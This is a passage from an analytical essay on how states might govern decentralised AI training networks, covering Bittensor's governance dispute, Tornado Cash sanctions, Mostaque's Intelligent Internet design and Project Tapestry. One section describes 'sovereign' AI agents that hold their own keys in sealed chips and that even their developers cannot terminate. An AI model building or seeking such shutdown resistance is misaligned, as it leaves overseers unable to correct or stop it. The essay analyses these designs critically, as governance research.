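Officials could try to count the participants together, because the limit applies to "linked data centers" as well as single ones. The term means sites that share resources and work as a unified whole, which arguably describes a training network. But the definition seems to have been written for companies with several sites, because such a company can count its chips, separate its customers and apply for a licence. If nobody operates the whole network, it is unclear who should apply.

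It may be equally unclear whom the computing is for. If a Chinese company pays a network to train a model, the computing is for that company. But if the company contributes machines and receives tokens like everyone else, it is supplying computing power, and the finished model may be available to the whole world. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so officials have a chance to clarify this. If they don't, the rule will mostly reach the network's largest owners and any cloud companies that rent machines to participants. Whether a state can also act against the people who write a network's software is a separate question.

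### Does governing compute mean governing all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to compute governance as a whole. He argues that a state that tries to govern compute will end up governing computing in general, because AI runs on the same chips, networks and software as other computing.

Supporters of compute governance reply that only specialised chips in large quantities matter. A registry of data-centre chips would not include phones or laptops, and a customer check that began at thousands of chips would not affect a student renting one. This is a good answer for the largest training runs. Pluralis-8B shows that consumer hardware can also train a model, but its training used only about a four-hundredth of the European compute threshold.

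The answer gets weaker as developers learn to do more with less computation. A regulator that wants to keep control of the same ability must keep lowering the threshold, so the rules will gradually reach cheaper and more ordinary machines. Mueller's objection would then be much stronger. If the threshold stays high, the state can leave most computing alone, but it has to prepare for abilities that many people can reproduce without its permission.

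## Who can give orders to a permissionless network?

To stop a decentralised training run by targeting its chips, a government might have to find hundreds of owners. Far fewer people write the network's software, hold most of its tokens or run its website, and some of them are easy to identify. Each of these groups is a control point, though orders to some would achieve more than orders to others.

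| Who receives the order | What they could do | What the order would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Core developers | Change the software or stop maintaining it | Copies of the code, and any part that nobody can change |
| Large token holders | Vote or sell, where tokens carry votes or steer rewards | Holders abroad or behind anonymous wallets |
| Validators | Refuse transactions or results | Validators that keep accepting them |
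| Websites | Block users or close | People who use the software directly |
| Exchanges | Stop trading the token | Private trades and foreign exchanges |
| Hosts | Shut down rented machines | Machines that participants own |
| Chip owners | Withdraw their hardware | Everyone else's hardware |

An order achieves little if users can quickly replace whoever obeys it. A network with thousands of machines may have plenty of miners to replace those who obey, but only three people who can change its code.

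### How Bittensor pays and scores

Covenant AI trained its 72-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, where each subnet is a separate market. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes how these markets work. A subnet's owner writes the rules for what miners do and how validators score their work. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens locked behind it. People without machines can delegate their tokens to a validator and share its earnings.

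At regular intervals, a procedure called Yuma Consensus combines the scores. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and score a miner at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Adding up the stake behind each score, starting from the lowest, the total passes half at 0.3. That becomes the benchmark, and the software cuts the 0.9 to 0.3. This keeps a small validator from enriching a friend with an inflated score. But if the third validator held 51% of the stake, the benchmark would be 0.9 and its score would stand. Validators also earn more when they agree with the majority, which gives small ones a reason to follow large ones.

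Lui and Sun found that stake was very concentrated in their data, which cover 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in over half of the subnets fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority. Rewards also followed stake more closely than quality. The correlation between stake and reward was about 0.80 to 0.95 for validators, while the correlation between miners' performance scores and their rewards was only 0.10 to 0.30.

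The 90% figure probably overstates how concentrated control of the scores is, because it includes miners. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. The number of wallets is also a poor measure of the number of people, since one person can own several wallets and one validator can hold tokens for many delegators. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data stop the day before a major redesign of Bittensor's rewards, so the present figures could be quite different.

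### Who can change the code

Lui and Sun compare holding a majority of stake to a "51% attack" on Bitcoin, in which someone with most of the computing power can rewrite recent transactions. On Bittensor, holders of a majority of a subnet's stake can decide who gets paid, but they do not control the ledger. Miners can join without permission, but Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that only an approved group of validators can add blocks of transactions, an arrangement called proof of authority. These validators are separate from the ones that score miners. A block becomes final once more than two-thirds of the group's voting weight agrees, so members with a third of the weight could stall the ledger by not voting.

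An even smaller group can change the rules. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, changes to the core software go through "sudo", an administrator's power controlled with three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which built the network. Any two of the three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, are enough to use it, according to a February 2026 roadmap from Bittensor. Large validators once voted in a senate, but by mid-2026 developers had removed it and there was no on-chain voting.

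Bittensor has been an exception to the general rule, given in the first section's table, that no single participant can halt a token-run network. In July 2024, after thieves used a malicious software package to steal about $8 million in TAO, the foundation put the chain into a "safe mode" that stopped transactions. A state could probably disrupt Bittensor more by compelling two keyholders than by seizing a thousand miners' computers. Participants could copy the code and start again under other keyholders, but they would have to persuade miners, exchanges and investors to join them.

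### Covenant AI leaves

On 9 April 2026, a month after finishing Covenant-72B, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, wrote that the promise that no single entity controls the network "is a lie" and called its governance "decentralization theatre". Supporters had made that promise in a charter on Bittensor's website, which commits signatories to protecting AI from total control by governments, powerful corporations and "the individuals signing this document".

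The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) lists Dare's allegations against Jacob Steeves, the Bittensor co-founder also known as Const. Dare accused Steeves of keeping effective control of the Triumvirate and using it to make changes without process or consensus. Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended the flow of new tokens to Covenant's subnets, taken away the team's power to moderate its own channels, deprecated its infrastructure, and sold tokens visibly to put pressure on it.

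The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day. He denied that he could suspend the flow of tokens and said he had no more privileges than an ordinary holder. He said he had sold some of the subnets' own tokens because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and that he did not know what "deprecating infrastructure" meant.

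Both accounts of the token flow could be partly true. Since December 2025 a subnet's share of new TAO had depended on how much TAO investors were moving into or out of it. A large holder could therefore cut a subnet's income by selling its tokens, without any special control over the network. Anyone can check the public ledger to see how much Steeves sold, but it doesn't record his reasons.

Steeves did not respond to the charge that he controlled the Triumvirate. Bittensor's documents confirm that three keyholders had the power Dare described, but not that he directed them. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reports that Steeves had become a standard participant in February, when the foundation abolished the post of chief executive, and that no central body could override decisions after that. The second claim conflicts with Bittensor's documentation, which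 still describes the Triumvirate's sudo power months later. BlockEden.xyz also reports that the foundation handed the core code to another team, Latent 11. That team could write upgrades, but the Triumvirate kept the power to put them into effect.

Covenant AI had some power of its own, because it could leave Bittensor with its staff and methods. Dare said the team would continue its training work elsewhere.

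### How far the token fell

Reported falls in TAO's price range from 15% to 25%, mainly because the reports cover different periods. The Block reports a drop from $338 to $285 within two hours, or nearly 16%. The price then recovered to $294 before falling to about $262, roughly 22% below $338. A Cointelegraph story reposted by index.vn reports a fall of around 18% over the 24 hours to Friday morning.

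The highest figure for the fall, roughly 25%, is the least reliable. It comes from BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (2026), which also gives a loss of $650 million in market value. With about 9.6 million tokens in circulation, that loss is only 20% of TAO's market value at $338 per token. The article also puts Covenant's exit in mid-April, several days late. BlockEden.xyz's other article gives a loss of $900 million in its headline. That figure fits the price of $242 two weeks after the exit, so it includes the effect of anything else that moved the market in between.

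It is also unclear how much of the fall came from Dare's accusations. BlockEden.xyz reports that Dare sold about 37,000 TAO ($10.2 million), and Cointelegraph found unusually heavy selling about a day before the announcement. One analyst called this a calculated exit, but the timing alone does not show who was selling.

### What changed afterwards

Steeves then let token holders compete for ownership of subnets, a change he presented as a direct answer to the recent exit, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor community presses Const on the conviction upgrade*. Previously, as Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* explains, an owner could stop managing a subnet and keep collecting 18% of its new tokens. Token holders can now lock a subnet's tokens to build up "conviction", a score that depends on how much they lock and for how long. The holder with the highest score can become the new owner.

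The change still depended on the people who held the keys. In May, takeovers were to stay off until someone sent a further sudo transaction, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Bittensor's *Releases* lists conviction-based ownership in July and an August update that requires a challenger to reach an 18% threshold with a single key. Challengers can now replace an absent owner. But in October, owners gained the right to set their own share of new tokens, from zero up to 33%, almost twice the old share.

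A planned voting system would put some limits on the Triumvirate. Under Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, only approved proposers could submit a change, and two of the three keyholders would have to accept it. Up to 32 large validators and subnet owners would then have one to two days to object. With all 32 seats filled, 17 votes would cancel the change. Otherwise, it would take effect automatically. These voters could not propose an upgrade or force the Triumvirate to accept one. Steeves had promised the system for the summer, but Bittensor's list of releases still did not include it in November.

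Steeves has conceded part of Dare's point. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* reports that he admitted in a June essay that Bittensor is not decentralised in the way Bitcoin is. He argued that decentralising too early locks in mediocrity, and that Bitcoin's creator also kept control for the first two and a half years. That argument is reasonable for a young network, but Bittensor's transaction records go back to at least March 2023, so it was already more than two and a half years old when he wrote the essay.

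### What sanctions did to Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, is the best-documented test of state power over permissionless software. It is a set of smart contracts, programs that the Ethereum network runs automatically. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 10 ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the money to a new address by proving that they know a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change the pools, but they could still change the website that most people used to access the pools.

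On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that the service had laundered more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Companies reacted within days. GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts, Circle froze about $75,000 of its dollar-backed tokens held at the sanctioned addresses, and Infura and Alchemy, which connect many wallets to Ethereum, blocked requests to the pools. The main website went offline.

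Many of Ethereum's validators, who take turns adding blocks, also complied. Most get their blocks ready-made through intermediaries called relays, and at the peak in November 2022, about 79% of new blocks came through relays that left out Tornado Cash transactions. This delayed the transactions but didn't stop them, because a transaction needs to be included in only one block. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If a share *p* of blocks excludes a transaction, and each block is independent of the others, the average wait is 12/(1 − *p*) seconds. That is about 57 seconds at 79%, and 20 minutes at 99%. To shut Tornado Cash out completely, a majority of validators would have had to reject other validators' blocks that contained its transactions, and they never did.

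*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the sanctions immediately and lastingly reduced the number of people using Tornado Cash, although the amounts passing through it partly recovered. Compliance was uneven among those who build and propose blocks. A small number who kept accepting the transactions did much to keep the service available, so its resistance to censorship was more fragile than Ethereum's size might suggest.

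The sanctions therefore changed the behaviour of companies with American business and of users who wanted to obey the law. They had no effect on the pools and only a limited effect on the hackers the Treasury had named. In March 2024 the tracing firm Elliptic reported that North Korea's Lazarus Group was using Tornado Cash again.

Partial compliance would probably disrupt a training network more than it disrupted Ethereum. When four-fifths of Ethereum's blocks excluded Tornado Cash transactions, Tornado Cash users waited about a minute. If the owners of four-fifths of the chips left a training run, it would take at least five times as long and might never finish.

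### The courts and Roman Storm

Six Tornado Cash users, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, sued the Treasury. On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The sanctions statute lets the government block foreign "property", and the court held that contracts nobody can change are not property, because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

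The ruling applies only to immutable contracts. It would protect Bittensor much less, because two keyholders can rewrite its software. The court also suggested that Congress could update the statute if it wanted to cover immutable contracts.

Prosecutors charged the developers instead. In May 2024, a Dutch court had already sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. In New York, prosecutors argued that Roman Storm and his partners had made money from a business that served criminals, and could have added controls to the website even though they could not alter the pools. In August 2025, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

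In March 2026 prosecutors told the court they wanted to try Storm again on those two charges, while Storm was asking the judge to throw out the conviction. Prosecutors have also cited the case of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older service called Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld his conviction, finding the forensic evidence against him reliable enough. The comparison gives the government only limited help, because Bitcoin Fog took possession of its customers' coins, whereas Storm could not touch the money in the pools.

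The prosecution may well have made other developers more careful, though that is hard to measure. It did not make the pools refuse any deposits. In terms of the five abilities, the state found people it could hold responsible, but this did not enable it to stop the software.

### Agents that hold their own keys

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, as well as answering questions. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) consider agents that control their own money on decentralised networks. The agent keeps its cryptographic keys inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Outsiders can verify which program is running there. The agent can pay for its own computing if it earns tokens, and the person who launched it cannot switch it off if its design includes no override.

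Hu and Rong call an agent of this kind "sovereign" in the narrow sense that no single party can shut it down. How sovereign it is depends on the systems it runs on. They distinguish six layers: cables, internet protocols, the blockchain, the network that supplies machines, the sealed chip and the agent itself. The more each layer resists interference, the greater the system's "infrastructural hardness".

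Some of Hu and Rong's examples are much harder to stop than others. Agents on the platform Spore.fun keep their keys in sealed chips on independently owned machines, issue their own tokens and can launch further agents. Hu and Rong report that even the developers cannot terminate these agents. Truth Terminal, an agent that obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, was much easier to stop because it depended on an X account, which the company could suspend.

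Responsibility gets harder to assign as control spreads out. A cable company does not know what its cables carry, and the owner of a machine cannot see inside the sealed part of its chip. The developer may have no control after launch, and the agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or punish it. Hu and Rong conclude that responsibility "systematically evaporates" from one layer to the next.

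That conclusion seems too strong. Hu and Rong argue, for example, that a validator who refused certain transactions would break the rules and face economic penalties, but at one point most Ethereum blocks excluded Tornado Cash transactions without validators being penalised for it. An agent also has running costs, and a state could pressure the exchanges that trade its token or the companies that sell it computing. Hu and Rong mention this kind of economic leverage. The chipmaker is another control point, because it issues and can revoke the certificates that let outsiders trust the sealed chip.

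The most obvious person to hold responsible is whoever launched the agent. Storm's conviction suggests that a court may punish someone for running a service even when part of it is beyond their control, although his continuing role in the website was important to that case. Someone who launched an agent and then walked away would be harder to hold liable. Courts could also hold liable people who knowingly profit from the agent, or hosts that keep serving it after a specific warning. Liability would not necessarily stop the agent, so if the agent is dangerous, the decision to leave out an override matters more than who pays damages later.

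### Control and takeover

If developers add an override for courts to use, others can also seize it. In May 2023, an attacker took control of the voting system of Tornado Cash, which let holders of its token change parts of the system other than the pools that held customers' money. The attacker hid malicious code in a proposal that looked routine and, after voters approved it, used the code to create 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones. The attacker could then take tokens that voters had locked up, but not the money in the pools, because no vote could change how the pools worked.

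Several of the powers that allow someone to correct Bittensor also allow someone to take it over. With two Triumvirate keys, a regulator could order an urgent correction, but a thief or a hostile government could also rewrite the network. The conviction rule lets investors remove an owner who has abandoned a subnet, but it also lets a rich outsider take over one that works well. Spreading these powers among more people makes a takeover harder, but orders then take longer to carry out. Tornado Cash's developers went furthest by making its pools impossible for anyone to change. This protected customers from the attacker in 2023, but it also meant the developers couldn't have blocked North Korean deposits into the pools even if they had wanted to.

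## How would sovereignty through participation work?

A government could try to become one of a network's keyholders or validators instead of giving them orders. If it can neither shut the shared system down nor build an equivalent one alone, it may get more say by joining.

### Why not build alone?

The June order took Fable offline after British firms had started building on the model. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* concluded from this that a country renting its AI from abroad leaves the "off switch" with someone else. That month the British government launched an AI hardware plan with a headline figure of £1.1 billion. In October George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, said Britain needed its own AI, which nobody abroad could cut off, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*.

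Few countries could do this at the scale of the leading companies. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%. Only 32 countries had data centres built for AI. The paper argues that no state can maximise control over important systems, access to the best technology, and consistent policy across government all at once. A country that insists on control will usually have to use weaker models.

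Song and colleagues recommend bargaining for access and keeping enough computing at home for critical services such as health care and defence. Grand Continent's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) proposes a shared, open "global stack" that belongs to neither the American nor the Chinese camp. Participation goes further than either proposal, because the state would take a formal role inside the shared system in the hope of gaining some control as well as access.

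### Owner, operator, regulator

A state could join as an owner of shares or tokens, as the operator of a node, or as the regulator of the models, nodes or services that accept its rules. Each role could give the state some of six powers.

| Power | Owner | Operator | Regulator of a compliant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Dividends, rewards or a higher price | Payment for the node's work | Taxes and licence fees |
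| Votes | If the shares or tokens carry them | If the node is a validator | Only if the network gives it a seat |
| Information | Accounts and other owners' reports | Whatever passes through its own machines | Reports that providers must file |
| Local rules | Only by winning votes | On its own machines | Across the compliant part |
| Refusal | Voting against a change | Declining to serve or sign | Denying a licence |
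| Exit | Selling | Disconnecting | Withdrawing recognition |

Income alone gives a state none of the five abilities that governing requires. Exit is useful mainly as a threat, and the threat works only if the other participants would miss the state's machines or money. A government running one small node among thousands could leave without anyone noticing.

The roles can also conflict. A state that owns tokens loses money if it regulates the network strictly enough to lower their price.

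### Mostaque's National Champions

Emad Mostaque's Intelligent Internet project has the most detailed design for how countries could participate. Mostaque previously co-founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI* describes an early version in which national or international "hyper nodes" would train large models, smaller nodes would adapt them to particular fields, and personal assistants would run on people's own devices. The *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper*, published in July 2025, develops this into a network with a shared ledger, a national layer for each country and a personal layer.

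Validators called National Champions would run the shared ledger, with twelve at launch and eventually at least one for every country. A Champion would operate a large computing cluster, vote on new blocks of transactions, and owe each person in its country a daily allowance of AI use. It would have to hold a licence and lock up a stake of coins. If it signed two conflicting blocks, missed too many votes in a row or handed in substandard work, it would lose its licence and part of its stake, and a replacement would be chosen by open tender.

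The admission rules don't require governments to be in charge, although the word "national" suggests that they would be. An applicant locks its stake, publishes proof of its hardware and waits a week for public objections. A majority of the network's Sentinels, AI agents that monitor the system, then has to approve it. None of these steps gives a government a veto over who becomes its country's Champion, so a private company could apparently win the place against the government's wishes.

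Mostaque's more recent plans give governments an even smaller role. In Shapira's 2026 interview *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, Mostaque described "state champions" whose shares would belong to every citizen, somewhat like a locally owned utility. He wanted something between a public and a private enterprise because, he said, governments "won't know what to do" and companies have the wrong incentives.

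**Coins.** The network would pay Foundation Coins, limited to 21 million, for useful work such as training a model, cleaning a dataset or answering users' requests. A block would create new coins only if it contained a receipt showing that someone had done such work. A Champion that suspected fraud could dispute the receipt, and the Sentinels would then rerun the check.

The payment schedule favours whoever joins first. Each block would create 50 coins at first, and the reward would halve every 210,000 blocks, so half of all the coins would exist by the first halving. Mostaque expects slightly more than 99% to be in circulation after about twelve years, which would take seven halving periods of about 1.7 years each. The twelve founding Champions could therefore earn a large part of the total supply before most countries had joined. The coins would also bring voting power, since the network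 weights votes by stake.

Each Champion would keep a separate national ledger, linked to the shared one. The country could require certain data to stay within its borders and would have its own money, called Culture Credits. Every transaction on the national ledger would carry a fee in these credits, at a rate that national policy could change.

But the credits would need a reserve of Foundation Coins behind them. If the reserve fell too low, the Champion would have to raise fees, borrow or issue fewer credits. A country that backs its currency with dollars is in a similar position, because it prints its own notes but cannot create the dollars behind them.

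**Guardians.** Three kinds of AI agent would watch over the network. Sentinels would check the work and the machines, Advisers would publish reports on risks, and Implementers would hold a time-locked key that could stop block production in an emergency. A stake-weighted election would install new versions of all three every six months. Many permissionless systems lack such an emergency stop, but a government could not order anyone to use it and could at most vote for the agents that held the key.

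A fifteen-seat Oracle Council would decide which kinds of work earn coins and how good the work has to be. Each seat would belong to an AI agent that splits a proposal into parts, has other agents test them, and then votes. Ten votes would pass a change, human overseers would sign it, and it would take effect after thirty days. A Champion could propose changes, but whoever chose the fifteen agents and the overseers could have more influence than any Champion. The whitepaper's chapter on governance does not explain who would choose them.

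Mostaque divides the launch into phases numbered 0 to 4. The founders publish and test the code in Phases 0 and 1. In Phase 2 the twelve Champions start the live network, and the founding Champions jointly control its treasury. The council takes over in Phase 3. Every country would get a Champion only in Phase 4, after others had written the rules and earned many of the coins.

Even then, many countries might not be able to join. Each Champion has to connect directly to every other one, with fast links over three separate physical routes. Twelve Champions make 66 pairs, but 193, one for each UN member, would make 18,528. The voting method in Mostaque's design might still work at that scale, since *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) tested it on more than 100 computers. The roughly 160 countries without an AI data centre would find it harder to pay for the links and a large computing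 cluster.

### Twelve votes

A block on the shared ledger becomes final when Champions with at least two-thirds of the stake have signed it. If there are twelve Champions with equal stakes, eight must sign, so the network can continue with four absent but halts with five absent.

Fewer Champions could do worse damage by cheating. Suppose four of them sign two conflicting blocks, one that pays some coins to Alice and another that pays the same coins to Bob. They show the first block to four honest Champions and the second to the other four, who haven't seen the first. Both blocks now have eight signatures, so both count as final and the ledger has split in two. Four is the smallest number that can do this, because any two groups of eight out of twelve share at least 8 + 8 − 12 = 4 members.

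If the requirement were raised to nine signatures, six Champions would have to cheat, but it would take only four absentees to halt the network. No threshold protects fully against both dangers. *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022) gives the usual rule for HotStuff that 3*f* + 1 servers can tolerate *f* faulty ones and need 2*f* + 1 votes. Ten Champions could therefore tolerate three faulty ones, twelve could still tolerate only three, and thirteen could tolerate four.

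Mostaque relies on HotStuff's mathematical proofs of safety. But HotStuff's leader collects three rounds of votes before a decision, whereas his Champions vote in one round. The proofs may not cover the shorter version, and the whitepaper contains no new ones.

A single government, as one Champion in twelve, could neither pass a block nor stop one. Five governments acting together could stop every block, but their own citizens would lose the service too, and they would risk their stakes and licences by missing votes. It is unclear how the network would punish all five at once, since a penalty presumably has to be recorded in a block and no block could become final while all five were absent.

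The five could also sign ordinary blocks but refuse any that contained payments from a particular wallet. The other seven would then have to leave those payments out to keep the network running. Partial refusal only delayed Tornado Cash transactions on Ethereum, but in the twelve-Champion network an alliance with five votes could impose its sanctions on everyone, including countries that had never agreed to them. This is probably the greatest power the design offers states, though Mostaque does not present it as a power.

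More members would make such a veto harder to assemble. With 193 equal Champions, a block would need 129 signatures, so 65 Champions could stop one by refusing to sign. The 27 members of the European Union would fall far short of that number. These figures assume equal stakes. If the rules let rich Champions lock up more coins, one Champion holding over a third of the total could halt the network.

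### What a government could decide

If a government did control its country's Champion, or could give it orders, the design would still leave many decisions to others.

| Question | Who would decide |
|---|---|
| Where must local data stay? | The country |
| What fee do local transactions carry? | The country |
| How many Culture Credits can it issue? | The country, within the reserve rule |
| How many Foundation Coins will there be? | The core software, which fixes the limit |
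| Which work earns coins? | The Oracle Council, from Phase 3 |
| Which datasets does the network approve? | Guardians and Champions at first, later the council |
| When does the network pause? | The Guardian agents |
| Must users prove who they are? | The core rules, which require no proof for a basic account |
| May a user call an outside AI model? | The user |

The identity rule would probably cause the most trouble. To open an account, a person creates a cryptographic key on their own device, and the ledger stores a fingerprint of the key without a name, so police investigating a basic account would have no name to look up. Users who want a larger allowance can choose to prove that they are real people, for example with a passport check that does not reveal their details.

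The daily allowance would also be hard to budget for. Mostaque wants each person to have one account, but without an identity check little stops someone from creating a thousand. He points out that mass-created accounts would never get more than the basic allowance. Even so, the Champion would have to supply a thousand basic allowances. A government could legally require the Champion to check everyone's identity, but the Champion would then have to break either the law or the network's rules.

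Corrections would be difficult too. Final blocks cannot be changed, so a national court could not reverse a stolen payment on the shared ledger. It could order its own Champion to support a correcting transaction, but seven other Champions would have to agree.

### What exists so far

The whitepaper leaves essential numbers open, including the size of a Champion's stake, the share of that stake it loses for misconduct, the number of votes it may miss, the waiting time for leaving, the reserve behind Culture Credits, and the split of the treasury's income between grants and destroying coins. It also doesn't explain how the first twelve Champions would get coins to lock up, when nobody can create any before the first block. A finance ministry could not work out from the whitepaper what joining would cost or how much it might lose.

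The company had not launched its network by 27 April 2026, when OYM Research's *Intelligent Internet* (2026) found no ledger, coin, validators or test version, and no named Champions. The company had about 18 staff, and Mostaque was its only director. It had released nine models, twenty datasets and a working software agent, all free to download. OYM Research, which reviews decentralised AI projects and is sceptical of this one, tested a medical model and found that it worked. All nine models are adapted from Alibaba's Qwen3, so the project depends on a Chinese company for its base models.

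Intelligent Internet's *The Blog*, which lists the company's releases, includes agents, medical models, a film-making tool and physics papers, but no launch of the ledger. Mostaque told Shapira that dozens of nations were lined up for a different product, a free system of AI agents that advises governments on policy. Governments that used it would receive advice but would not gain a vote.

### Participation without a coin

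Two other versions of the idea don't use tokens or voting thresholds. O'Reilly uses "architecture of participation" to mean a system without central gatekeepers that anyone can extend by following shared protocols, and that returns value to those who take part. The early web and open-source software worked like this. In O'Reilly's view, free trade was supposed to work this way too, but a few powerful countries and firms ended up setting the terms.

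O'Reilly's main example is Brazil, whose public institutes Fiocruz and Butantan make many of the country's medicines but depend on imported ingredients. The government wants to make more of those ingredients at home. O'Reilly calls this federation rather than decoupling, because Brazil would keep trading but no single supplier could cut it off.

Applied to AI, the argument is mostly about physical capacity. O'Reilly compares open weights to a drug patent and data centres to the laboratory, and warns that "open weights running on three companies' servers is not sovereignty". A country can replace a model much faster than it can build a power grid. But O'Reilly doesn't want every country to build its own version of the leading models, because that would repeat the mistake of Mastodon, which tried to rebuild Twitter with better rules and never reached the scale it hoped for. Countries would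 do better to work on what the large companies neglect, such as protocols that let different firms' agents work together, AI that is accountable to local courts, and models for problems with no profitable market.

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Belli bases sovereignty on agency, interoperability and openness. Agency means being able to make choices that matter, such as switching suppliers, setting conditions, adapting a system or helping to write international rules. Belli calls this "agency under constraint" because every country will still depend on others for something. Interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, makes switching easier, but only if another supplier exists.

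Openness helps less than its supporters often assume. Large firms can build free components into their own products and keep most of the profit, and a government whose staff cannot modify or audit open software remains dependent on people who can. Belli therefore wants states to pool resources through shared computing centres, joint purchasing and common standards, with help from development banks. Belli concedes that the hard part is making such cooperation last between countries with unequal abilities and competing interests.

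Belli also proposes three tests for initiatives presented as sovereign. They should increase a country's ability to make independent choices, reduce lock-in, and preserve openness without creating new weaknesses. Mostaque's network would do fairly well on the first because of its local data rules, and its open code would let countries copy the system and start again. It would do badly on lock-in, because a departing Champion has to wait for its stake and its country's credits depend on a coin that only the network can create. A shared computing centre that could run any open-weight model would pass more easily, although it would still need imported chips.

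### A seat is not control

Critics can fairly object that a place in a system does not give a country control of it. A country's Champion would pay for the machines, lock up money and guarantee a service to millions of people, while others wrote the software and chose the agents that set the standards. Bittensor's investors have a similar problem, because the keyholders decide on changes to its code. Song and colleagues warn that cloud companies sell "sovereignty as a service" in the form of local data centres and hardware packages that look independent but deepen the customer's dependence. A national licence from a network could become another product of that kind.

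The usual reply is that most states have no better option. Britain had no vote when Washington cut off Fable, and no foreign government has a vote at Moonshot. One vote in twelve would at least let a state see how the network works and try to form alliances. Small countries accept similar terms in international organisations, where they seldom get their way alone but have more influence than they would from outside.

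This reply is convincing when the alternative is depending on a hosted model, but less so when the alternative is downloading one. A ministry with its own copy of a Kimi model can run it without a stake, licence or vote. It lacks only a say in the next version. A network could offer that say only if it trained models worth having, and Covenant-72B is much weaker than Kimi.

A government would therefore lose little today by waiting until such a network works and its rules are complete. But under Mostaque's payment schedule, a country that joined a successful network five years after its launch would find that others had already earned more than four-fifths of the coins.

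## What does a government gain by running a node?

Mostaque's network has no nodes yet, but a few other projects already let countries run part of a shared system. Indian and Australian institutions have trained models together without exchanging their data. A private company rents a 13-machine section of a network in Switzerland and Liechtenstein. European governments have supported nodes of a common blockchain for several years.

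A health ministry that runs a node with a model on it can keep patients' records in its own data centre. If a foreign supplier withdraws its service, as Anthropic did with Fable, the local model keeps working. The ministry can also record who uses the model and for what, and in some networks running a node gives it a vote.

A downloaded model offers all of this except the vote, so joining a network is worth the extra trouble only if it brings something more, such as influence over the next version or a service that other countries recognise. A ministry that runs a node still depends on others for chips, the base model and the network's rules.

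### How Project Tapestry works

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 so that institutions in different countries could train a shared model. Its chief science adviser, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, complains in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* that most of the world downloads today's open-weight models but almost no one shapes the process of making them.

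About 30 researchers and technical leaders met in Paris in May to plan the system. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a repeating cycle:

1. Every partner receives the same base model.
2. Each partner trains its copy on its own data and its own machines.
3. The partner sends back the changes in the weights and keeps the data.
4. The core of the project reviews these changes, combines them and sends out an improved base.

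This resembles DiLoCo's rounds, except that Tapestry's sites belong to different institutions and someone has to approve a change before it enters the shared model.

Partners also have the right to build derivatives, which they own and control. India, for example, could adapt the base to its languages and laws without sharing the result. This right is a limited gain, because the licences of many open-weight models already allow the same thing. But a download doesn't offer the third step, in which a country's own data can improve the model that everyone uses next.

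The workshop considered four ways to contribute data. A partner could publish it, let the consortium train on it but not share it further, train on it locally and share only the changes in the weights, or use it only in a derivative model that the consortium never sees.

### Who controls the shared model

The AI Alliance says that Tapestry has "no single authority over the run", but on the same page it calls for "centralized technical integration", and in June it described the base model as "developed centrally". Partners may well control their own sites, but whoever runs the core would choose which of the partners' changes to accept.

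Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, wants "anti-capture" to be built into the design rather than only promised, so that no partner loses what it has because someone else changed their business model or strategy. A copy of the weights on the partner's own machines provides that protection, but it doesn't stop the core from ignoring the partner's contributions. To prevent that, the partner would need rules on how reviewers decide and some way to appeal. The groups that would work out such rules are still provisional, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical website.

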